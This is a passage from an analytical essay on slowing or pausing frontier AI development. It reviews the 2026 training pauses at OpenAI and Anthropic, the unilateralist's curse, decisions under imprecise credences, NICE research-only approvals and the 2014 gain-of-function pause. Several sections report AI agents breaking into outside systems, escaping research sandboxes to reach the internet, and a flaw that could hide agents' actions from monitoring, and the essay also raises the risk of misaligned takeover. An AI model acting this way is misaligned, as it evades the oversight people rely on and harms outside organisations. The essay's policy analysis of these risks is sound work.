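If the largest feasible training run doubles in size every six months, a two-year pause allows a run 16 times as large as the last one before the pause. AI might then skip the stage at which people could have learned from its failures, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

This objection is strongest against a pause that stops training but doesn't limit chip production or research on algorithms. If the pause also slowed those, and D rose to 12, the factor would be 4. (Both values of D are invented.) Developers could also agree to restart in steps instead of using all the extra computing power at once.

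Shah's other objection was that a slowdown would mainly affect careful developers. For example, the public might demand limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, but those limits would not apply to a company that claimed to be making only powerful tools.

### What people have tried since

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI development. According to *What's Happening Now*, the letter got enormous press coverage but made essentially no difference to the pace of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now considers the letter premature. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that he compares studying them to learning human psychology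 from bacteria.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and adopted the arms-race argument as company policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Anthropic suggested a way for the whole world to slow or pause AI development together. It said the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

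In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. In August it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the attack by its agents on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. In September, after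 a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Between those pauses, on 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

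On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the next concrete step, Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

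To help show what these attempts taught, the table answers four questions about each, as far as they could be answered in early December 2026.

| Attempt | Could it be done? | What did it cost? | Did rivals slow down? | Did risk fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Nobody paused | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes, for some training | Unknown | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own | Unknown |
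| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes, for 11 days | Unknown | No clear sign | Probably, for one kind of accident |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Apparently, for one pretraining run | Part of a short lead | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### What the pauses cost

The evidence is strongest on whether a company can stop. OpenAI did so twice, and neither pause needed a law or an agreement with competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only part of their work. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

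Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The post still concludes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

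The downside is less clear. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and rarely lead their Chinese competitors by over a year. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest American rival, and 12–23% of a lead of 6–12 months over China. These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic may recover some of the time.

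Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much harm the delay does either. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. The company had also released new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet affected what customers could buy. Any harm to customers will come later, if better models arrive late.

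Anthropic also gave up some capabilities research. It has moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. If they stay in their new jobs, the reassignment could slow the company for longer than the six weeks.

### Whether rivals slowed down

Google's releases show how hard it is to tell whether rivals reacted. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's proposal in September. His support did not stop Google from launching the models, but Google had probably trained or at least planned them before then. All four came out before Anthropic's announcement, so they can't be a response to it.

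Two companies may also pause at the same time without influencing each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work last summer after discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each might have done the same if the other had carried on.

There is better evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same almost immediately. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies copy such practices because job candidates and customers reward them. Unlike an evaluator, though, a delay puts a company behind its rivals. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that even the promise of access has weakened in practice because companies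 have intellectual property to protect.

These events partly test Grace's guess about convincing the leaders. Several of them now say AI should slow down, and so far this has led to short, partial pauses at two companies. It is too soon to say she was wrong, but agreement among leaders has not yet been enough for an industry-wide slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

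### Whether risk fell

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that pausing can improve safety. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so organisations with no connection to OpenAI may also be safer.

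The fixes probably made another escape less likely, but it is hard to say by how much. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

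It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from stopping, since OpenAI might have found the same flaws by assigning the same people to the search while training continued. But continuing to train a model that might escape would have been dangerous. Even perfect containment would not show whether a more capable model would try to escape, so the pause provides little evidence about the long-term danger that worries Grace and Amodei.

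### How governments have responded

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions support the claim that an international slowdown would be hard to arrange, but they don't show that it would do harm.

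Governments have been more willing to ask for better safety practices than for slower development. On 29 September, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Neither commitment limits how fast the companies develop AI.

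The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In another declaration, the "Paris call", six governments and ten companies supported independent testing, early warnings, and shutting systems down when something goes wrong. But the American and Chinese governments, Google, and Meta did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. If the signatories keep their promises, they may develop some of the tools that a slowdown would need, such as inspectors that rivals trust.

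### From two weeks to several years

People who want to slow AI disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that doing so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

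Amodei still calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. These are separate claims, and Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. An agreement with China would show that a joint pause was feasible, but someone could still think that even a universal pause would do more harm than good.

A two-week pause at one company can't settle either claim. Engineers can repair a faulty configuration in two weeks, but alignment research may need years, so the pause misses most of the benefit that a long slowdown might bring. It also misses most of the harm. With D at 6 months, the next training run could be only about 5% larger after a two-week pause, compared with 16 times as large after two years, so nobody could learn about the dangers of a large overhang from the shorter pause.

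The reward for breaking an international pause also grows as the pause continues, because whoever secretly resumes can use the computing power and better algorithms that have built up during it. Each country therefore needs increasingly good evidence that the others have stopped. OpenAI did not have this problem, because it could check its own computers and resume whenever it liked.

### What to measure during a pause

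A company that plans a pause could make it much more informative by giving its original training schedule to an outside evaluator beforehand. The evaluator could then confirm the delay and record how much computing power the company used for each purpose. This would show whether work had stopped or had moved to smaller experiments.

Evaluators inside several companies could record whether managers changed their plans after hearing about a rival's pause. They should compare plans made before and after the announcement, so that they don't mistake an old decision for a reaction. These records would be more informative than model release dates. If training schedules normally vary with a standard deviation of about six weeks, it would take about eight separate six-week delays to show, by the usual standard for a trial, that the pauses had delayed models.

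Companies could also run the same security tests before and after the pause, adding some new methods of attack so that they don't just check old repairs. For comparison, they could give the same staff the same amount of time to look for flaws while ordinary training continued, if this was safe. The difference between the two results would show how much of the benefit came from stopping.

How quickly staff find problems would give some idea of how long a pause should last. Suppose they find 40 serious flaws in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. If the number keeps halving, they will find about 80 in total, 60 of them in the first two weeks. If they are still finding 40 a week after two months, ending the pause would leave many problems undiscovered. The count includes only problems that people can detect in current models, so a falling count would not show that stronger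 models will be safe.

Anthropic has begun an experiment that could produce repeated measurements. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, though safety research may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to limit how quickly AI can speed up its own development. After each wait, evaluators could report which dangers the company had found and whether, without the wait, it would have used the model before finding them.

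Even so, the short wait might be a poor guide to the effects of the long one. If a company trained four such models a year, it couldn't use its newest model for this research about 15% of the time under a 14-day rule, and about 99% of the time under a 90-day rule. Having to use the previous model almost all the time might slow its research much more, and the company would have a stronger reason to describe capabilities research as safety work.

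The evidence that would help most with an international slowdown can come only from companies in more than one country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree. A two-week joint pause by American and Chinese companies would test whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run and whether each side would believe the inspectors' reports, neither of which would be tested by a six-month pause at one company.

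## When a group should keep an exclusion, and in what form

A joint pause needs the agreement of several companies and at least two governments, but a company can run most trials by itself. It may decide that a trial is worth running even though most others in the field object. The objectors may be wrong about the strategy but still right that the company shouldn't go ahead alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

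Many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*. If any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member makes the decision. The group will then act too often, even if everyone means well and nobody is biased.

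Suppose an action has a true value V, which is negative. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The probability that at least one of N people wrongly sees a benefit is

1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.84, so any one person makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

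The same thing happens in reverse when any member can block an action. If V is +1, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten people wrongly judges the action harmful and vetoes it. The table compares three ways for the ten to decide.

| Who decides | Chance of going ahead if V is −1 | Chance of going ahead if V is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 82% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.2% | 99% |
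| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 18% |

The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good argument for deciding as a group, but not for a ban. A majority vote can approve or forbid a trial, and in this example it rarely does either wrongly. Requiring unanimous consent creates a similar problem to the curse, because one member's mistaken objection can block a worthwhile trial.

The vote does this well only because the ten people make independent errors. If they all relied on the same faulty argument, they would make the same mistake, and every figure in the table would be 16% or 84%. A field that shares an untested belief about a strategy may be close to this.

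Independence also affects how much a lone supporter should defer. Suppose V is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and one person favours the action while nine oppose it. If everyone judged independently, the supporter has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of being right. If the nine opponents got their view from the same two people, they count as only two opinions, and the supporter has a 16% chance of being right. A lone supporter should therefore find out whether the opponents reached their conclusions separately before acting.

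People can also allow for the curse without consulting anyone, by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues consider actions whose true values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors. They calculate that each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1. This reduces the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9% when the true value is −1, and still leaves a 94% chance when it is +1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, likewise argues that it is a mistake to think the curse affects all agents, including rational ones.

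Some people doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice to conform, since lone dissenters began much of what people now consider progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the wishes of most colleagues with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissent may be easier to remember. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of it. By the same reasoning, more deference could make things worse in a field with a strong taboo against a strategy.

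### What the group should vote on

In the single-number example, the strategy was worth −4 on average, but a trial of it was worth 1. Ten people who accept those numbers should all vote against using the strategy but in favor of running the trial. A group that asks only whether a strategy seems good will miss trials like this one.

If the group approves a trial, sharing the results can also weaken the curse. Suppose the evidence halves everyone's errors and the errors remain independent. The chance that at least one of the ten wrongly uses a strategy worth −1 then falls from 82% to 21%. A ban on trials leaves people's errors as large as before, which is dangerous if some of them may ignore the ban.

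It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the ability, so polling only those who could act would favour the action. In AI, a vote among frontier companies would leave out everyone who declined to start one because they thought it too dangerous. There are also good reasons to include people the action would affect. But Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result.

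Groups have managed joint decisions of this kind. American microbiologists began their recombinant DNA moratorium in mid-1974 and replaced it with joint guidelines in February 1975. I suspect the moratorium was short partly because the scientists who had stopped the work also wanted to resume it.

People can defer to a group without changing their minds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who thinks a ban is mistaken can obey it while publishing arguments against it and designing the trial they would run if the group lifted it.

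Many trials don't raise the problem. If a team trains a small model, keeps it off the internet and deletes it afterwards, the main effects on other people come from what the team publishes. Wider agreement may then matter more for the decision to publish than for the experiment.

### Firm rules and gradual loosening

A group may also keep a ban because it doubts its ability to judge exceptions well. People engage in *motivated reasoning* when they start from the conclusion they want and look for arguments to support it. Almost any project produces information, so a team that wants to run an experiment can always argue that "we might learn something".

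Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals for trials, of which 10 are worth +1 each and 90 are worth −1 each. It approves 90% of the good ones and, because the applicants argue well, 40% of the bad ones. That comes to 9 good trials and 36 bad ones, for a total of −27. A ban gives 0. The committee does better than the ban only if it approves fewer than 10% of the bad proposals. (These numbers are invented.)

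The argument for the ban here relies on rule consequentialism, a moral theory described by Bostrom and colleagues that judges a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it. On that view, a ban can be right even though it sometimes forbids a good trial, as long as a more permissive rule would let through enough bad ones.

Gradual loosening is a related danger. If each exception allows 20% more exposure than the last, no single step looks large to a committee that always compares a new request with the one it has just approved. But after ten exceptions the permitted exposure is about 6 times what it was at the start, and after 25 it is about 95 times. Some critics oppose research on using a model's internals in training for a similar reason, because they expect companies to treat the research as permission.

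The usual alternative to a ban is to let the committee use its judgement, but a group can also set firm rules for getting an exception. It can fix a limit on total exposure in advance, so that 25 small steps use up the same allowance as one large one. Each exception can expire automatically, and the committee can require applicants to identify a decision that the trial might change.

Health economists have a way to make such claims specific. In *Informing a decision framework*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) ask what value an uncertain quantity would have to take to change a decision, how likely that value is, and what people would gain if they learned the truth immediately. An applicant who can't answer these questions has not shown that the information is worth anything. Someone other than the applicant should check the answers, because people can overestimate how likely they are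 to change their minds.

A stricter process will reject some good trials too. If the committee in the example approved only 5% of the bad proposals and 50% of the good ones, it would run 5 good trials and 4.5 bad ones, for a total of +0.5, barely better than a ban. So the case for firm rules is strong when good proposals are rare and hard to recognise, but weaker when the group can choose the trials itself instead of waiting for enthusiasts to propose them.

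### When credences are ranges

All these calculations assume that people can give a single number for the chance that a strategy helps. Some people can't, and might say only that the chance is between 10% and 60%, with no reason to prefer one number in that range to another. Philosophers call this an *imprecise* credence. They use *cluelessness* for a related problem, in which the arguments on each side are so hard to weigh that a person can't say which option is better.

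With equal stakes of 10 and a 10% to 60% chance that the strategy is helpful, using it is worth between −8 and +2. The table shows how the range changes after a trial with the same error rates as before, which gives good readings for 80% of helpful strategies and 20% of harmful ones.

| Result | Chance that the strategy helps | Value of using it |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 10% to 60% | −8 to +2 |
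| One bad reading | 3% to 27% | −9.5 to −4.5 |
| One good reading | 31% to 86% | −3.8 to +7.1 |
| Two good readings from independent trials | 64% to 96% | +2.8 to +9.2 |

After one good reading, a positive and a negative value are both still likely, and the range is slightly wider than before. A bad reading settles the question in favour of the ban, while two good readings settle it in favour of use, so the number of trials matters. If a group would adopt the strategy after one good reading, a single trial is worth between −1 and +4, and the group's most pessimistic member should object. If it would adopt the strategy only after two good readings, two trials are worth between +0.28 and +3.68, and even the pessimist should agree to them if their cost and danger total less than 0.28.

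This depends on knowing how reliable the trial is. In the table, a good reading is four times as likely from a helpful strategy as from a harmful one. If the strategy's distant effects matter most, people may be unsure whether a good reading is evidence for it or against it. Suppose they know only that the ratio is between one half and four. One good reading then leaves the chance that the strategy helps between 5% and 86%, and a second leaves it between 3% and 96%. Each good reading makes the group less certain because they don't know which way to count it. This seems to me the best argument that trials can't settle some questions about AI strategy, and running more of the same trials doesn't answer it.

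Bradley and Steele give an example in which people with imprecise credences might even pay to avoid free information. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten in each, but nobody knows how many black marbles each urn holds. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble will come from. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Since half the marbles are black, the chance of winning is exactly 50%, and the bet's expected value is +1.

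Before deciding whether to bet, a person can find out which urn the coin toss selected. Whichever it is, they don't know how many of its marbles are black, so the chance of winning is now anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to +3. Someone who always chooses the option with the best worst case will refuse the bet and get 0. They can foresee this, so they would give up any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is.

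Bradley and Steele think a rule that requires people to pay to stay ignorant must be faulty. They prefer one that works like a committee in which each member holds one of the possible credences. The committee rejects an option only if all its members think some other option is better. They prove that under this rule looking at free evidence is always permissible, though avoiding it may be permissible too. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better.

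Cluelessness can make it reasonable for a group with a ban to refuse even a trial that would use no resources and pose no danger, but it doesn't make running one wrong. Real trials do use resources and pose dangers, which can be a reason to refuse. A group that keeps a ban because of cluelessness should therefore say which resources or dangers concern it.

### What people can learn under each kind of ban

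A group that decides to keep an exclusion can choose among several forms, and it can add an end date to any of them.

| Form | What people can still learn from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban, including study | Accidents, rule-breakers and people outside the ban's reach | Nobody can collect the evidence needed to lift it |
| Ban on use, with study allowed | Theory, simulation and small experiments | Research makes use easier, or nobody pays for the research |
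| Staged trials with joint approval | All of these, plus direct results at each stage | A few members block every stage, or each success makes the next approval too easy |
| Ban that expires or has a set review | Whatever the ban allows in the meantime | The review is late, or has no new evidence to consider |

Staged trials let a group stop after a small loss, but the approval rule matters more as the number of stages grows. If ten people voted at each of three stages, making fresh, independent judgements each time, a strategy worth +1 would pass all three 96% of the time under majority rule but 0.6% of the time if each stage needed unanimous consent. The second figure is too low because real opinions would carry over from one stage to the next, but repeated vetoes can still easily turn a staged programme into a ban.

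### "Only in research" decisions

Health services have had a formal version of the middle ground for years. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service on which treatments to provide, can recommend a treatment *only in research*, which means patients receive it only as part of a study. It can also recommend *approval with research*, which makes the treatment generally available while researchers collect more evidence.

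Claxton and colleagues explain why it can be a mistake for NICE to approve a treatment, even one it expects to be good value. Once NICE approves a treatment, the manufacturer has little reason to pay for more research, and doctors may consider it unethical to run a trial in which some patients don't get it. Approval can therefore prevent people from finding out that the decision was wrong.

Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of being worth +10 a year and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Approving it now is worth 2 a year, or 20 over ten years, if approval ends the research. Restricting it to a study for two years, and then approving it only after a good reading from the 80/20 trial, is worth 4 a year for the remaining eight years, or 32. The restriction is better as long as the study takes less than five years. (This ignores the cost of the study and the effects on the patients in it.)

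Claxton and colleagues summarise the decision in seven questions:

- Is the treatment expected to be good value?
- Would approving it commit significant costs that nobody could recover?
- Does more research seem worthwhile?
- Could that research still happen after approval?
- Will other uncertainties resolve themselves over time?
- Is the research worth its cost?
- Is early approval worth what it gives up?

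Only the first is about whether the treatment seems good on present evidence. If approval would make the research impossible, or would commit a lot of money that nobody could get back, restriction may be better even for a promising treatment. Price matters too, but Claxton and colleagues say some treatments should remain restricted even if they are free, because they may do harm.

An AI company that adopts a new training method could create a similar problem. Once all its models use the method, the company has nothing to compare them with. Allowing the method only in experiments would preserve the comparison.

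NICE could in principle approve a treatment and withdraw it later if nobody did the promised research. Claxton and colleagues say the threat of withdrawal isn't credible, because people don't consider it ethical to take a treatment away from patients for that reason alone. A group can therefore require research more easily before general use than afterwards.

### Permission to study is not enough

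The outcomes of NICE's decisions partly support this. Pijeira Perez and Hughes (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved*, reviewed the conditions that NICE attached to drugs in its main appraisal programme. NICE later received new evidence on 9 of the 13 drugs (69%) it had restricted to research, but on only 7 of the 41 (17%) it had made available on condition of further research. Claxton's argument about incentives would predict this difference. But NICE has come to prefer the second, more permissive kind of decision, so there may have been less time to gather evidence on some of those 41 drugs.

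However, researchers fully delivered what NICE had requested for only 2 of the 9 restricted drugs that came back and 4 of the 7 others. Most of the new evidence also had a possible or serious risk of bias.

The United States has a similar scheme for Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022) found 27 cases since 2005 in which Medicare agreed to pay for something as long as researchers collected data on it. Medicare decided in only four cases, after 4 to 12 years, that it had enough evidence to drop the requirement and keep paying. Four of the 27 had no approved study or patient registry. One of these was home oxygen for cluster headaches, which Medicare agreed in 2011 to pay for within studies. Ten years later nobody had set one up, because the treatment offered little profit and the patients were hard to study. Medicare then gave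 up and left the decision to its local contractors.

A ban that allows research can work like a full ban if nobody has the money or motive to do the research. *Coverage With Evidence Development* recommends deciding at the start who will pay, what questions the research must answer and when to review the results. Some agencies have moved in this direction. *Early health technology assessment* describes a pilot that NICE began in 2022. Each early decision comes with a plan for collecting the missing evidence, and NICE checks whether the plan is realistic. Medicare's guidance, CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), includes a section on how these arrangements end.

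AI safety has the same difficulty with strategies that no company can sell. If a funder bans the use of a strategy but says it welcomes research on it, we can check its sincerity by looking at whether it funds any.

### The gain-of-function pause

On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. These experiments are only part of gain-of-function research. The health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) defines "gain of function" as any change that gives a biological agent new or stronger abilities. The National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the pause to recent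 safety incidents in federal laboratories.

The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover. It could not stop privately funded work, but the government asked those researchers to pause voluntarily. Labroots' *Studies on potential pandemic pathogens put on pause* reported that testing of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless it was likely to make them more dangerous. The pause therefore banned one kind of trial and still allowed most related study.

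The government used the pause to assess the risks and benefits of the research, with help from a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The first finding in NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, was that there are many different types of gain-of-function study. This gave people who had argued about the whole class a reason to consider the types separately. The assessment also compared the research with other ways to get the same benefits.

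But the pause did not show how dangerous the experiments were. The working group considered Gryphon's assessment thorough, according to the minutes of a January 2016 meeting (NSABB, 2016), but there were too few data to predict how likely an accident was or how bad it would be. Gryphon could compare the risks of different kinds of work, but could not estimate the absolute risk. Researchers could in principle have collected much of the missing information.

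The record also cannot show whether the pause prevented a disaster. The pause covered 21 studies for a little over three years, or about 67 study-years. At an invented rate of one serious escape per 1,000 study-years, it would have prevented 0.07 escapes on average, and there would most likely have been no escape even without it. Such a small reduction can justify a pause if an escape could kill millions, but people have to make that case by estimating the risk, not by pointing to three years without an accident.

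The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government replaced a ban on a class of experiments with joint approval of individual ones. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explained that experts from several fields would review, before funding, each proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus or other agent capable of causing a pandemic. The scientists who scored proposals for quality were told to leave this danger out of their scores so that a separate group would judge it.

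Scientists remained divided over the benefits and risks even with the new process, as the journalist Burki reported at the time. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some experts thought the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish results responsibly.

### How a ban should end

The pause had no end date. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the process would probably finish in 2015, but it took two years longer. When a ban ends with an event that its supporters control, they can extend it by working slowly, even if they don't mean to.

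An end date creates pressure to decide, but the group also has to settle in advance what happens if it misses the date. Delaying the review helps people who want to use the strategy if the ban lapses by default, and helps the ban's supporters if it renews by default. When the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, it makes sense for the ban on use to continue. The group could still let the ban on small, contained trials lapse, so that a delayed review doesn't also stop people from learning about the strategy.

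A ban can also end when particular evidence appears, but this works only if people are allowed and funded to collect that evidence. A company that promises to reconsider a ban once there is proof of safety, but forbids the experiments that could provide it, has made the ban permanent. In the example with a range of credences, the group should ask for two good readings from independent trials.

A group that wanted to ban training against a model's internals could combine these terms by forbidding the technique in frontier models while allowing and funding experiments on small ones. It could promise a vote after twelve months, or earlier if two independent teams found that detectors kept out of training still worked. If the vote didn't happen on time, the ban on frontier use would continue, but its supporters would have to publish their reasons for keeping it and name who was responsible for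 holding the vote.
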